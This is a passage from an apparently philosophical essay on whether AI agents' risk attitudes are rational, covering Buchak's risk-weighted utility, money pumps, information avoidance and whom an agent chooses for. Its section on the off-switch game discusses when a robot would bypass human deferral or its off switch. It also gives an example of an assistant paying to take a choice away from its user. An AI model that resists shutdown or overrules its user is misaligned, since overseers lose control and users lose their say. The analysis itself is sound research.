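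In *Utility Engineering* (2025), Mantas Mazeika and colleagues came closest to testing expected utility theory itself, and not only caution. They inferred utilities from a model's choices between pairs of outcomes, and did the same for lotteries over those outcomes. They then compared each lottery's utility with the probability-weighted average of its outcomes' utilities. The two would be equal for an expected-utility maximiser, and the difference shrank as models became more capable. But the average difference can be small even when a model has a consistent bias in particular kinds of choice, and finding such a bias takes paired choices like Allais's.

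None of these studies gives a 2026 frontier model a set of paired choices that isolates the independence axiom, so they show neither that any such model systematically violates it nor that such models satisfy it. On simple lotteries over tokens, GPT-5.6 Sol would probably pass, because a model that maximises expected tokens switches at the same amount in both choices. Claude Opus 5, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.2 are better candidates for a violation, particularly when they choose on behalf of a human, because their certainty equivalents there are well below the risk-neutral level, which a violation could help explain. Large sums of money are worth testing for the same reason, even in models that are risk-neutral about tokens.

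## Whether such an attitude is a mistake

Suppose a developer runs these tests and finds that, however the questions are worded, the agent takes the sure $40 over the coin flip, and the 75% chance of $100 over the even chance of $100 or $40. The orthodox view is that such an agent is irrational. The best-known argument against this view is in Lara Buchak's book *Risk and Rationality* (2013). According to Ahmed's review of the book, *Lara Buchak's Risk and Rationality*, she considers maximising expected utility sufficient for rational preference but not necessary. If she is right, the agent would be rational both before and after retraining, so the developer would need some other reason to retrain it.

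### The argument from means and ends

Buchak, in *Risk and Tradeoffs*, which consists largely of extracts from the book, argues in four steps:

1. To be instrumentally rational is to take the means to one's ends, whatever those ends are.
2. An agent's desires determine how much it values each outcome, and its beliefs determine how likely each act is to bring that outcome about.
3. Desires and beliefs leave open how to trade a better worst case against a better average.
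4. Rationality does not dictate one answer to that question, any more than it dictates one set of desires. An agent may therefore settle the trade-off for itself, within limits.

On this view, Nate and Kate simply had different strategies for getting a good dinner. Buchak objects that expected utility theory requires them both to go by the average, and that this requirement needs a defence.

Most critics would object to the last two steps. The course text *Risk* argues for averaging on the grounds that a good rule should consider every outcome and weight each in proportion to its probability. REU also considers every outcome but does not weight them proportionally, so the argument works only if we already accept proportional weighting, which Buchak denies. The blog post *Buchak on risk and rationality III* (2014) raises a related worry, that the preferences of someone who violates expected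 utility theory don't match her own estimates of how valuable her options are. Buchak could agree that $50 is the best estimate of what the coin flip will pay, but deny that an agent must rank options by such estimates, since the flip never actually pays $50.

We can also state the disagreement in terms of axioms. The table uses Buchak's amounts, and each row is a choice between $10 more if a coin lands heads and $20 more if it lands tails. The last column shows what an REU agent prefers if its utility is linear in dollars and r(0.5) = 1/3.

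| $10 more on heads | $20 more on tails | REU agent |
|---|---|---|
| $10 on heads, $150 on tails | $0 on heads, $170 on tails | Indifferent |
| $110 on heads, $150 on tails | $100 on heads, $170 on tails | Indifferent |
| $10 on heads, $50 on tails | $0 on heads, $70 on tails | Indifferent |
| $110 on heads, $50 on tails | $100 on heads, $70 on tails | Prefers $20 more on tails |

An expected-utility maximiser that is indifferent in the first three rows must also be indifferent in the last. Its indifference in the first two rows shows that it values going from $0 to $10 as much as going from $100 to $110, so it should accept the same trade for either. The REU agent also values these two steps equally, but the weight it gives a step depends on whether the step improves the worse or the better result of the coin flip. The extra $10 improves the worse result in the first three rows and the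 better result in the last.

Buchak compares this to redistribution: we might approve of taking $20 from the best-off person to give $10 to the worst-off, but not the reverse. But everyone in a society gets their share, while only one side of the coin comes up. Defenders of the independence axiom rely on this difference, since what heads would have paid is of no use to the agent if the coin lands tails. Buchak's best answer is that the agent has to choose before the toss, when it can only choose a whole gamble.

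Appeals to the axioms have not settled whether such an attitude is a mistake. Stefánsson (2018) examined what he considers the strongest axiomatic argument against ordinary caution, such as refusing an even chance of winning $200 or losing $100. He found that the argument depends on an assumption which people who think such caution can be rational should doubt anyway.

### What the argument does not permit

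Buchak limits how an agent may settle the trade-off. Her conditions on the risk function ensure that a lottery is worth at least its worst outcome and at most its best. Requiring the agent to respect stochastic dominance also rules out looking only at the worst case, because an agent that did so would be indifferent between a 1% and a 99% chance of $100.

Dominance rules out little else. An agent with r(p) = p¹⁰ respects dominance and values the coin flip for $100 at about 10 cents. An attitude can therefore be rational in Buchak's sense even though hardly anyone would want an assistant to have it.

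The axioms also require the agent to have stable beliefs about how likely events are. An agent that thinks heads is less likely because heads would pay it is making a mistake about the coin, and Buchak's argument does not justify this. A developer therefore has reason to ask the agent for its probabilities as well as its choices, since unwarranted pessimism can lead to the same choices as caution.

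### Redescribing the outcomes

Some defenders of expected utility reply that the agent has not violated the theory. Pettigrew (2020), in *Risk, rationality and expected utility theory*, argues that the orthodox theory can accommodate every preference that Buchak's can. In the running example, we could do this by treating the lottery as part of each outcome and subtracting a penalty from the outcome's utility for how risky the lottery was. With r(p) = p², the penalties are 25 for the coin flip, 18.75 for the 75% chance, 15 for the even chance of $100 or $40, and nothing for the sure $40. The expected utilities are then 25, 56.25, 55 and 40, the same values that REU gives, so the agent makes the same choices while maximising expected utility.

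The same redescription works for any REU agent, which again raises the worry that we have too much freedom to redescribe outcomes. The reply is more convincing when the penalty represents something real. A person might be anxious while waiting for the coin to land, so $100 won that way could be slightly worse than $100 from a safe source. But for an agent managing someone's budget, $100 buys the same things either way. Without evidence that the risk itself harms the agent or its user, the redescription seems to relabel the agent's caution rather than explain it.

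### Whether caution is a desire

In *What Is Risk Aversion?*, Stefánsson and Bradley (2017) agree with Buchak that expected utility theory is too strict, but think she misdescribes risk attitudes. Buchak takes the risk function to represent how an agent goes about realising its aims, which she thinks is neither a belief nor a desire. Stefánsson and Bradley point out that a cautious person would rather hold $5 than an even chance of $10, and tries to bring this about by hedging and turning down bets. Buchak herself describes desires as attitudes that we try to make the world fit, and caution seems to meet that description. She can reply that preferring one route to a goal is different from having a further goal, but someone who prefers the safer route presumably also wants to take it.

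On Stefánsson and Bradley's account, people have desires about chances as well as outcomes. One person may value a half chance of $100 at exactly half as much as $100, and another may value it at less than half. Orthodox theory rules out the second attitude because it assumes that chances matter only as a means to the prizes. Stefánsson and Bradley reply that this assumption is itself a claim about what is worth wanting, so an agent can reject it and still be consistent.

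This is an objection to REU, but it doesn't show that the agent has made a mistake. It does affect what a developer should expect, because desires about chances can differ from one good to another. Stefánsson and Bradley's example is a professional gambler who is risk-neutral in the casino but very careful with his health. Several language models are risk-neutral about tokens but cautious about large sums of money, and they might be similar. If Stefánsson and Bradley are right, retraining such an agent also changes what it wants, even if it still values every dollar equally.

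The two accounts predict different prices for some bets. Suppose one coin is fair, and another has either two heads or two tails, with no evidence about which. An REU agent with r(p) = p² would pay $25 for a bet that wins $100 if the fair coin lands heads, and the same for a bet on the trick coin, because it thinks heads is equally likely on both. Suppose instead that the agent's caution is a desire about chances, so that it values a chance p of $100 at 100p² dollars. A bet on the fair coin gives it a half chance, worth $25. A bet on the trick coin gives it either a certain win, worth $100, or no chance of winning, worth nothing, so it should pay the average, $50. Most people prefer known chances, which is evidence that their desires about chances do not take this form, but a trained agent's might.

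### A gamble among other risks

The REU values so far treat each gamble as if the agent faced no other risks. Under expected utility theory, an agent can replace part of a lottery with its value without changing the value of the whole, but this is not generally true under REU. With r(p) = p², an equal chance of $0, $90 or $180 is worth $50. The lower two outcomes form a coin flip worth $22.50, but replacing them with $22.50 reduces the lottery's value to $40. Buchak therefore requires agents to apply the theory to final outcomes that include everything they care about.

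*Taking Risks on Behalf of Another* mentions that Thoma and Weisberg have questioned whether REU can still accommodate choices like Allais's, because even a sure million dollars leaves the rest of life uncertain. Suppose Allais's lottery A pays $1 million for sure, while B probably pays $1 million but might pay $5 million or nothing. Let $1 million have a utility of 1 and $5 million a utility of 2, and let r(p) = p². If we ignore other risks, an REU agent prefers A, which has a value of 1, to B, which has a value of 0.9901. But if we add a bell curve with a standard deviation of only 0.2 for everything else that might happen, B's value is 0.900 and A's is 0.887, so the agent prefers B and no longer makes the usual Allais choices. A steeper risk function doesn't help, because one steep enough to make the agent prefer A again also reverses its preference in the other Allais pair.

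An agent with r(p) = p² and linear utility values a lottery at the average of the worse of two independent plays. If the agent's other risks are large, they mostly determine which play is worse, and the coin flip has less effect on this. The flip for $100 is worth $25 to the agent on its own, but $37.50 when added to an independent even chance of winning or losing $50. If the agent's other gains and losses follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of $100, the flip is worth about $43.23, so the agent should take it over the sure $40. It should still take the 75% chance in the other choice, so both choices now match a risk-neutral agent's.

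A defender of REU could say that a million dollars also makes the rest of life safer, or that agents may decide for themselves which outcomes to treat as final. Thoma and Weisberg found that the first reply lets REU accommodate the Allais choices only for a narrow range of numbers. The second works better, but it makes REU's advice depend on which outcomes the agent treats as final. It is most plausible for an agent that manages a single budget and has no stake in anything else. But if the money belongs to a user, the final outcome is presumably the user's wealth, which is exposed to many other risks.

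Some rules that violate independence avoid this problem. Weighted-linear utility can do so, although Bottomley and Williamson's *Rational risk-aversion* (2024) defends it on other grounds, including that it lets an agent's attitude to risk depend on the stakes. Suppose utility is linear in dollars and an outcome of $x has a weight of exp(−0.0042x). The value of two independent risks is then the sum of their separate values, so the agent's other risks cancel out of every comparison. This agent values the coin flip at $39.65, the 75% chance at $66.34, and the even chance of $100 or $40 at $66.24. It therefore makes both of the REU agent's choices, whatever independent risks it carries.

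However, this version of the rule violates dominance for larger prizes. It assigns a value of about $63 to an even chance of $400, but only about $15 to an even chance of $1,000. Weights that level off for large sums could avoid this, but the other risks would then no longer cancel exactly.

### Why it matters what utility measures

Buchak's argument assumes that two agents can value outcomes in the same way and still choose differently. This is impossible if utility only summarises choices in the way expected utility theory prescribes. Agents that choose differently would then have different utilities by definition, and an agent whose choices fit no utility function would have no utilities.

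Stefánsson and Bradley use a story from Bengt Hansson to show what this view leaves out. A gambler refuses to trade his only copy of a favourite book for an even chance of no copies or three. An analyst concludes that he is risk-averse, but the gambler says he is risk-neutral and has almost no use for a second or third copy. We can't tell from the choice alone who is right, but it seems clear that they disagree about something. Stefánsson and Bradley add that utilities can't simply be a record of choices if we want to use them to explain or recommend those choices.

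Buchak tries to avoid depending on this view. She gives a set of axioms, weaker than those of expected utility theory, that let us derive an agent's probabilities, risk function and utilities from its preferences alone. But the method assumes that the agent follows REU. Someone who applied Pettigrew's redescription to the same choices would attribute different utilities to the agent and no special attitude to risk. To show that an agent values every dollar equally and is merely cautious, we therefore need either evidence other than its choices among gambles or a reason to prefer one interpretation of those choices.

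A good fit between risk-weighted expected utility (REU) and an agent's choices is not by itself a reason to think the agent's risk attitude is correct. *Measuring Belief and Risk Attitude* (2019) uses REU to interpret agents because it describes real behaviour better than expected utility does, but does not claim that agents ought to choose this way. A developer might likewise find that an REU curve predicts an agent's answers very well and still think the agent is making a mistake.

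### What could fix a trained model's utilities

The agent's stated goals are the most natural place to look. If its instructions are to save as much money as possible, and it says that every dollar counts equally, then its caution looks like a strategy for pursuing that goal. But instructions are rarely this precise, and a model's account of its reasons may be wrong. Choices that involve no risk are a useful check. Health economists usually use such choices to measure how good different states of health are, for example by asking how much time in good health is worth a longer time in poor health. A developer could ask how many minutes of computing an agent would use to secure its first $40, and how many to secure another $60. If the agent weighs every minute equally and would use one and a half times as many for the $60, that is evidence that its utility is linear in dollars.

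The attitude might also be judged against the reward the model received during training. If the reward was the number of dollars earned, and training pushed the model towards the highest average reward, then the model's caution looks like a failure to learn what the developer wanted. Thoma (2022) observes in *Risk Imposition by Artificial Agents* that standard design methods imply, at least in the ideal case, that agents will pursue their programmed goals risk-neutrally. She adds that instrumental rationality does not obviously require this.

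We can't infer what a model values directly from what its developer rewarded. A model rewarded for earning dollars may not value dollars, or may not value them in proportion to the reward. The reward also may not be a function of outcomes. If human raters preferred answers that took the safe option, the model received more reward for choosing a sure $40 than for choosing a gamble that happened to pay $40. The reward would then explain the model's caution, but we couldn't use it to work out how much the model values each outcome.

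There may also be no fact about how much the model values each dollar beyond its dispositions to choose, so that nothing determines its utilities. Buchak's defence in its original form and the accusation that the agent pursues its own values badly both depend on such a fact, so neither would apply. The remaining dispute would be whether rational choices must satisfy independence or only Buchak's weaker axioms.

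I think evidence from stated goals and riskless choices is the most promising, because it bears on what the agent values rather than on how it came to choose as it does. But using such evidence for trained models has so far only been proposed. Thoma suggests instead that we judge artificial agents by the human ends they serve. The utilities would then come from people, which raises the separate question of whose attitude to risk the agent should have.

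### Stable attitudes and erratic choices

Buchak defends agents that keep to one trade-off. Suppose an agent takes the sure $40 when that option comes first and the coin flip when the order changes. Each choice is consistent with some risk function, but no single risk function is consistent with both. Claude Opus 5 shows a milder form of this sensitivity to order. Buchak's argument does not defend that sensitivity, even if it defends the caution that remains after averaging over both orders.

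Buchak's argument also doesn't cover choices that change when the same outcomes are described as losses instead of gains, because her rule uses the outcomes themselves and so gives the same answer under both descriptions. Even more clearly, it doesn't cover the language models that bid more for a limited St. Petersburg game than for the full one, because they violated dominance.

An agent's choices can also vary in a consistent way. It might be more careful with a pension than with a small prize, or when it acts for a more cautious user. A single risk function may fail to describe all of these choices, but desires about chances that differ between goods might describe them. To distinguish such variation from instability, a developer can change the wording while keeping the good, the stakes and the user fixed. If the agent's switching amounts then move as much as they do when the good changes,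 there is little reason to think that it has a separate attitude to each good.

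## What the attitude costs over a sequence of choices

Buchak defends an agent that takes a sure $40 in one choice and a 75% chance of $100 in another, but these preferences conflict when the choices come in sequence. Suppose the agent holds a ticket that pays $100 if a coin lands heads. If the coin lands tails, the agent chooses between $40 and a second flip for $100 or nothing. Before the first flip, the agent prefers to plan on taking the second, which gives it a 75% chance of $100 overall, but once the coin has landed tails it prefers the $40.

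A first coin toss pays $100 on heads. On tails, the agent can take $40 or flip a second coin for $100 or nothing. Before the first toss, an REU agent with r(p) = p² values the plan to take the $40 at 55 and the plan to flip again at 56.25, so it plans to flip again. But if the first coin lands tails, it values the second flip at only 25 and takes the $40. It abandons its plan even though it has learned nothing about the second coin and still values every dollar equally.

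An expected-utility maximiser sticks to its plan, because the $100 that either plan pays on heads doesn't affect its choice. The CARA agent plans to take the $40 and takes it, while the risk-neutral agent plans to flip again and does.

### Trades that leave the agent worse off

A money pump is a series of trades, each attractive to the agent at the time, that leaves it with less than it could have kept for free. In *Money-Pump Arguments*, Gustafsson (2022) uses money pumps to argue that rational preferences must satisfy the axioms of expected utility theory, though for continuity he finds only something close to a money pump. His opening example is a professor who prefers contract A to B, B to C, and C to A. The dean charges $20 for each swap. After three swaps, the professor has the original contract back, has lost $60, and would still accept another swap.

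The REU agent's preferences are not circular, so a trader needs a coin toss to exploit it. Suppose the agent's ticket pays $100 on heads and $40 on tails. Before the toss, a trader offers to replace the $40 with a second flip for a fee of 50 cents. The trade raises the ticket's value to the agent from $55 to $55.75, so the agent accepts. If the coin lands heads, the agent ends up with $99.50. If it lands tails, the trader offers to swap the second flip back for $40, again for 50 cents. The agent values the flip at only $25, so it accepts and ends up with $39. If it had kept its original ticket, it would have had 50 cents more on heads and $1 more on tails.

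The trader could charge much more, because the agent would pay up to $1.25 for the first swap and up to $15 for the second. But the trader can't keep repeating the swaps with the same ticket, because the agent's preference changes only once, when the first coin lands tails.

### Foresight

This agent is short-sighted because it treats each trade as the last. If it knew what the trader would offer, it could reason backwards. It would see that on tails it would buy back the $40, so the first swap would cost it money and gain it nothing. It would therefore decline the swap and keep a ticket it values at 55. It would have to give up the plan worth 56.25, because it would know that it would not carry that plan out.

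Gustafsson describes another pump for agents with foresight. In terms of the running example, the agent now starts with a ticket that pays $100 on heads and gives it the second flip on tails. The trader announces that on tails the agent can exchange the flip for $40 at no charge. The agent knows that it would accept, so it values its position at 55. The trader then offers to withdraw the later exchange for 50 cents, paid now. The agent pays, because the 75% chance of $100 is worth 55.75 to it after the fee. It could have had the same chance for free by turning down both offers.

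A similar argument applies to Allais's lotteries. People usually prefer A to B and D to C. Suppose an agent with those preferences has an even chance of receiving B or C. It would pay to swap B for A or C for D, whichever it received. But an even chance of A or D is the same gamble it started with: a 50% chance of $1 million, a 5% chance of $5 million and a 45% chance of nothing. An agent that foresees both swaps would rather pay a smaller fee at the start to avoid them, so it also pays for a gamble it already had.

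### Sticking to the plan

The agent could instead resolve to take the second flip and do so even if the first coin lands tails. Neither money pump would then work, but on tails the agent would turn down $40 for a gamble that it values at $25.

Philosophers call this resolute choice, and Gustafsson rejects six versions of it. If the agent still prefers the $40 when it takes the flip, it is choosing against its preference. If making the plan changed its preference, it escaped the pump only by giving up the preferences the argument was meant to criticise. It might instead care about keeping to its plans, but Gustafsson asks why it should once the reasons for making the plan no longer apply.

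These objections assume that a rational choice depends only on what can still happen. A defender of REU could reply that the $100 the agent might have won still matters after tails. This reply is harder to accept than Buchak's defence of a single choice, which relied on the agent having to choose a whole gamble before the toss. Here the agent makes its second choice after the toss, when its only options are $40 and the flip.

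Gustafsson also considers an agent that cannot depart from a plan it has adopted. He finds this implausible of people, who can always change their minds, and adds that the ability to bind oneself is a further option, which a trader could charge for. But a developer could easily store a software agent's plan and block any departure from it. The resulting agent would be safe from these traders, whether or not it counts as rational.

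The agent might still be awkward to work with. On tails it refuses the $40 it would accept if offered the same choice without the earlier toss. A user who saw only the last step would have trouble predicting its choice. An agent that lost its notes between sessions, or handed the task to another agent without passing on the plan, would go back to taking the $40.

### Refusing to trade

An agent can also avoid money pumps by refusing every trade, but an agent that manages a budget has to trade to be useful. In *There are no coherence theorems*, the philosopher Elliott Thornley proposes a more selective policy, under which the agent never chooses an option that it strictly disprefers to one it has already turned down.

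Thornley designed this policy for agents whose preferences violate completeness. Suppose an agent has no preference between a Fabergé egg and its wedding album, and adding a dollar to the egg does not create one. The agent might swap the egg for the album, and then the album for the egg less a dollar. The policy rules out the second swap. It also never requires the agent to act against a strict preference, as long as the agent's strict preferences are transitive and it foresees the trades.

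The policy doesn't help the REU agent in the same way. Suppose the agent refuses to pay 50 cents to cancel the later exchange, and the first coin lands tails. It strictly prefers the position it turned down, worth 55.75, to both the $40 and the flip, so the policy forbids both of its remaining options. If we applied the policy to whole plans instead, it would rule out the plan to take the $40, worth 55, and allow the plan to flip again, worth 56.25. But after tails the agent strictly prefers the $40, so following the policy would be another way of sticking to a plan despite its current preference.

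### Coherence arguments

Thornley mainly disputes the prediction that sufficiently advanced AI agents will maximise expected utility. Some writers on AI safety base this prediction on certain "coherence theorems". They claim that, according to these theorems, any agent that cannot be represented as maximising expected utility is liable to choose a strategy that is worse than another in some respect it cares about and better in none. They expect sufficiently advanced agents to avoid such strategies, and therefore to maximise expected utility.

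Thornley replies that no such theorem exists. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem identifies the preferences that expected utility can represent, but it doesn't cover trades or exploitation. Money-pump arguments do cover exploitation, but they need further assumptions, such as that the agent will not follow a policy like his. He adds that Gustafsson's arguments for the other axioms depend on completeness.

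Rejecting completeness helps the REU agent less than an agent with gaps in its preferences, because REU ranks every pair of lotteries. Gustafsson also notes that his money pump against the plainest violations of independence, where both conflicting preferences are strict, does not assume completeness. The REU agent violates independence in this way, so its defenders have to reject another assumption, most plausibly that an agent should ignore what can no longer happen.

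*Will AI Avoid Exploitation?* (Bales 2023) also rejects the argument from exploitation to expected utility. Riley Harris's summary of the paper lists three claims that would together let us predict how advanced AI will behave: it will avoid exploitation, avoiding exploitation means maximising expected utility, and we can predict what expected-utility maximisers do. Bales argues that all three are false. The running example gives some reason to doubt the last two. An REU agent that sticks to its plan escapes both pumps without maximising expected utility, and we can know that an agent maximises expected utility without knowing whether it will take $40 over the coin flip.

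### Whether a deployed agent would meet such trades

Gustafsson assumes that preferences are irrational in every situation if they would force an agent into an irrational choice in some possible situation. A developer doesn't need this principle and can ask how often the situation will arise and how much loss it will cause.

To exploit the agent, a trader would need to know its attitude to risk and make offers at the right moments. If the agent had foresight, the trader could take at most $1.25 on a ticket that the agent values at about $56, or roughly 2%. The money pump may also fail if the agent takes its other risks into account. As the previous section showed, an REU agent that faces other gains and losses with a standard deviation of $100 would choose the coin flip over the sure $40, so it would keep to its original plan without any effort.

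The agent can lose money even when no one is trying to exploit it. Suppose an agent buying parts for a factory picks a cheap but unreliable supplier as its backup. When the main supplier fails to deliver, the agent decides the backup is too risky, pays a cancellation fee and switches to a dependable one. It has paid for a reversal it could have foreseen. A developer could look for this pattern in records of the agent's work, but would have to rule out good reasons for a reversal, such as new information about the backup.

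### Paying not to know

The same preferences can make the agent avoid information. Suppose someone has tossed the first coin and covered it, and the agent must decide now what it will do if the coin shows tails. It chooses the second flip, which makes its position worth $56.25. If it looks at the coin before choosing, it will take the $40 on tails, which makes its position worth only $55. The agent would therefore pay up to $1.25 to keep the coin covered until it has chosen.

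In 1967 the statistician I. J. Good proved that an expected-utility maximiser never has a reason to do this, under certain conditions. Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, gives a sketch of the theorem. Let E be any of the things the agent might learn, with probability p(E), and let f be any of its options. Then

Σ p(E) · max EU(f | E) ≥ max EU(f),

where each maximum is over the agent's options and the sum is over everything it might learn. The right-hand side is the value of choosing now. The left-hand side is the average value of choosing after learning. The agent could always ignore what it learned and choose the same option regardless, which would give it the value on the right. Choosing the best option for each E can only raise that average.

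The theorem assumes that learning is free, that it does not change the agent's options or utilities, and that the agent is certain to update its probabilities correctly. For an REU agent, the proof fails even when these conditions hold, because the value of a plan is not the average of the values of its parts. Taking the $40 is the better choice after tails, but it makes the whole plan worse.

An REU agent still values some information. Suppose it must choose between $40 and a coin flip for $100, and it can first get a free forecast of the flip. If the forecast is always right, the agent can take the flip when it will win and the $40 when it won't. It values this even chance of $100 or $40 at $55, so the forecast is worth $15 to it.

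Now suppose the forecast is right only 70% of the time. After a favourable forecast, the agent values the flip at 0.7² × 100 = 49 and takes it. After an unfavourable one, it takes the $40. Before hearing the forecast, it has a 35% chance of $100, a 50% chance of $40 and a 15% chance of nothing. It values this prospect at 40 × 0.85² + 60 × 0.35² = 36.25. Since it can have $40 without the forecast, it would pay up to $3.75 not to hear it.

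The table gives the most each agent would pay for each of three kinds of information. A minus sign means the agent would pay to avoid the information.

| Agent | Result of the first coin, before planning | Forecast that is right 70% of the time | Forecast that is always right |
|---|---|---|---|
| REU, r(p) = p², utility linear in dollars | −$1.25 | −$3.75 | $15.00 |
| CARA, α = 0.01 | $0 | $8.79 | $25.57 |
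| Risk-neutral about dollars | $0 | $5.00 | $20.00 |

The CARA agent is also cautious, yet it would pay more for either forecast than the risk-neutral agent would, so caution alone does not explain the REU agent's refusal. The REU agent avoids only forecasts that are right between about 63% and 77% of the time. It would ignore a less accurate forecast and welcome a more accurate one.

According to Neth, Buchak's explanation is that agents who care especially about worst cases give extra weight to the risk of misleading evidence. This fits the forecast case well, because the agent gives extra weight to the 15% chance that a favourable forecast will lead it to give up $40 and get nothing. It fits the covered coin less well, because seeing tails doesn't mislead the agent.

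In both cases, an agent that could trust itself to stick to its plan would have no reason to avoid the information. It could hear the forecast and take the $40 anyway. The refusal is therefore harder to defend as ordinary prudence, because the agent is protecting itself only from its own later choice.

Refusing free evidence is probably a more important problem for a deployed agent than money pumps. Free but imperfect evidence is common, and an agent that declines a quality check or a second opinion can do worse even when no one is trying to exploit it. A developer can test for this by offering the agent free forecasts of different accuracy and seeing whether it turns any down.

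### Deferring to a human

A human's decision can also be a source of information. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) uses this idea to give a robot a reason not to disable its off switch. In the model, the robot's objective is to maximize a human's utility, but it is uncertain about U, the utility an action would give her. It can take the action at once, switch itself off (which gives her a utility of 0), or propose the action and let her decide.

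If she approves the action exactly when U is at least 0, proposing it gives her U when the action is good for her and 0 when it is bad. The researchers prove that a robot maximising her expected utility never does worse by proposing, and does strictly better if it thinks the action could be good or bad. They call the reasoning exactly analogous to the theorem on free information.

Neth illustrates this with an example from Stuart Russell. An assistant called Rob could book an expensive hotel for Alice. Rob treats every value between −40 and 60 as equally likely to be what the booking is worth to her. Booking at once has an expected utility of 10. If Rob asks first, Alice approves with probability 0.6, and the booking is then worth 30 on average, so asking has an expected utility of 18.

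Neth objects that the proof requires the robot to maximise expected utility. Agents that follow REU sometimes avoid information, so they might not want to find out what Alice prefers. The worry is reasonable in general, but it doesn't apply to the game as Hadfield-Menell and colleagues define it. Whatever the value of U, asking gives Alice at least as much as booking at once or doing nothing. Any robot that respects dominance, as REU agents do, will therefore be willing to ask. With r(p) = p², Rob values booking at −6.67, doing nothing at 0 and asking at 7.20.

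Most of Neth's case doesn't depend on the robot's attitude to risk. He discusses REU and similar rules in a single paragraph. He also argues that a robot may avoid information if it lacks precise probabilities or is unsure whether it will update correctly. Exact updating is computationally intractable, so he expects real agents to have some doubt about their own updating.

His remaining argument is that Alice's answer may be misleading, because Rob mishears her or because she isn't honest about what she wants. Suppose Rob thinks the booking is worth between −10 and 90 to her, again with every value equally likely. Booking at once has an expected utility of 40, and asking first has an expected utility of 40.5 if her answer is always accurate. If her answer is wrong more than about 1.2% of the time, a Rob that maximises expected utility will book without asking. Her opinion might still be useful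 to Rob, but in this game Rob can't go ahead after she refuses.

An REU agent is more willing to ask in this example. With r(p) = p², Rob values booking at 23.33 and asking at 24.30 if the answer is always accurate, and it prefers asking as long as the error rate is below about 2%. Asking removes most of the outcomes in which Alice dislikes the hotel, and a cautious robot gives those outcomes extra weight.

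Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had already allowed for human error, giving the example of a self-driving car that should not offer an off switch to the toddler it is taking to preschool. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the model to arbitrary beliefs and kinds of human irrationality, and finds that the robot's choice depends on only five statistics. Making a robot an expected-utility maximiser therefore doesn't guarantee that it will defer. Neth responds to the suggestion that such failures may be rare by pointing out that one irreversible mistake could be catastrophic, and that people often send misleading signals about what they want.

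The robot's attitude to risk matters more when the human's decision reveals only part of what the robot is unsure about. Suppose a user holds the ticket that pays $100 on heads and offers $40 or a second flip on tails. Her assistant can commit her to the second flip now, or let her choose after she has seen the first coin. Both value every dollar equally and have r(p) = p². The assistant knows that she would take the $40 on tails, so it values waiting at $55 and committing at $56.25. It would spend up to $1.25 of her money to take the decision away from her, even though it shares her values and her attitude to risk. The user would agree to this if the assistant asked her before the toss, but if the coin landed tails, she would wish it had waited.

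Retraining the assistant could make this better or worse. A CARA assistant with α = 0.01 prefers that she take the $40 on tails, so it would leave the choice to her. A risk-neutral assistant values committing at $75 and waiting at $70, so it would pay up to $5 to overrule her. Neth accepts that not building agents with unusual risk attitudes may be safer, but he considers this a significant drawback because many people have such attitudes and might want their agents to share them.

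## Whose attitude to risk the agent should have

Whether users want an agent to share their attitude to risk is a different question from whether the attitude is rational. Suppose Buchak is right, and an agent makes no mistake when it takes a sure $40 over a coin flip for $100. The attitude can still be worth changing. An investor who keeps all her own savings in cash may not be making a mistake either, but if she did the same with a client's savings, the client could reasonably complain. If Buchak is wrong, the agent's irrationality may still be worth leaving alone, because it may cost the user only a dollar or two in an unusual sequence of trades, while retraining takes effort and could disturb behaviour that the user likes. Whether to change an agent's attitude to risk therefore depends partly on whom the agent is choosing for.

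### Standing in for a user or for a designer

The moral proxy problem, as Thoma calls it, is the difficulty of saying whom an artificial agent acts for. She has in mind agents such as self-driving cars and nursing robots, which make decisions without constant human input but can't bear moral responsibility for them. Since people build these agents to serve human ends, she treats each one as a proxy that decides on some human's behalf. That human could be the user, or whoever made such decisions before the agent took over. It could also be someone who controls the behavior of many agents, such as a designer or regulator.

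In one of Thoma's examples, an automated centre has to send a rescue team to one of two accidents. At one, the team will certainly save one person. At the other, it has an even chance of saving three people or nobody. Every life counts equally, and the options don't differ in any other relevant way. A risk-neutral centre would take the gamble, which saves 1.5 people on average. Thoma thinks that many people would choose to save one person for certain, even with time to reflect, and that this would be neither irrational nor immoral. For anyone who disagrees, she lowers the chance of saving three people from 50% to 34%. A risk-neutral centre would still have to take the gamble, because it saves 1.02 people on average.

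Thoma argues that if the centre is a proxy for the human coordinator it replaces, it should reflect the caution that people endorse after careful thought. But a designer or regulator makes many such choices at once. Over enough independent accidents, the gambles will almost certainly save more people, so a proxy for the designer should be risk-neutral in each choice.

Her other example is a self-driving car that approaches someone stumbling at the roadside. If the car stays in its lane, it has a 0.3% chance of killing that person. If it changes lanes, it has a 0.1% chance of causing a crash that kills two people in another car. Thoma expects many people to stay in the lane to rule out killing two people, even though the expected number of deaths is higher.

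This is weaker evidence of caution, since people may prefer staying in the lane because it means doing nothing. The REU agent with r(p) = p² would change lanes. Its rule roughly doubles the weight of both small risks, so it counts staying as a loss of 0.0060 lives and changing as a loss of 0.0040. The same agent would choose the certain rescue, since it values the gamble at only 0.75 lives. A developer who wants to match considered human caution therefore can't assume that an agent that is cautious in one setting will be cautious wherever people are cautious.

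Users and designers would sometimes agree once they understood each other's position. For example, if every owner sets a car to drive selfishly, all of them may be worse off than under a compulsory, more considerate setting, so each has a reason to accept the designer's choice. Thoma points out that her examples are different. One rescue doesn't affect the odds in another, so a cautious coordinator gets nothing in return for accepting a rule that requires the gamble.

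Both answers have drawbacks. Designers who adopt the user's perspective have to build agents knowing they will almost certainly do worse in total, and regulators have to let them. Designers who adopt their own perspective take over decisions that individuals used to make, and their agents will make some choices that users reject even on reflection. Thoma sees a case for the user's perspective in the liberal ideal that the state and powerful companies should stay neutral where reasonable people disagree. Users are also closer to the harm, since they decide to deploy the agent, may be in danger themselves, and have to live with the memory. The case for the designer's perspective is that designers settle thousands of choices at once, and to build a cautious agent they would have to ignore consequences they can foresee.

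In a shorter version of the argument, Thoma says that the right answer isn't obvious and may vary with the context. A reader asks in a comment whether the user's perspective gives designers any answer, since it permits both rescues. It does if the agent has a particular user whose attitude can decide between them, but otherwise the designer still has to pick one of the permissible attitudes.

### Who answers for the result

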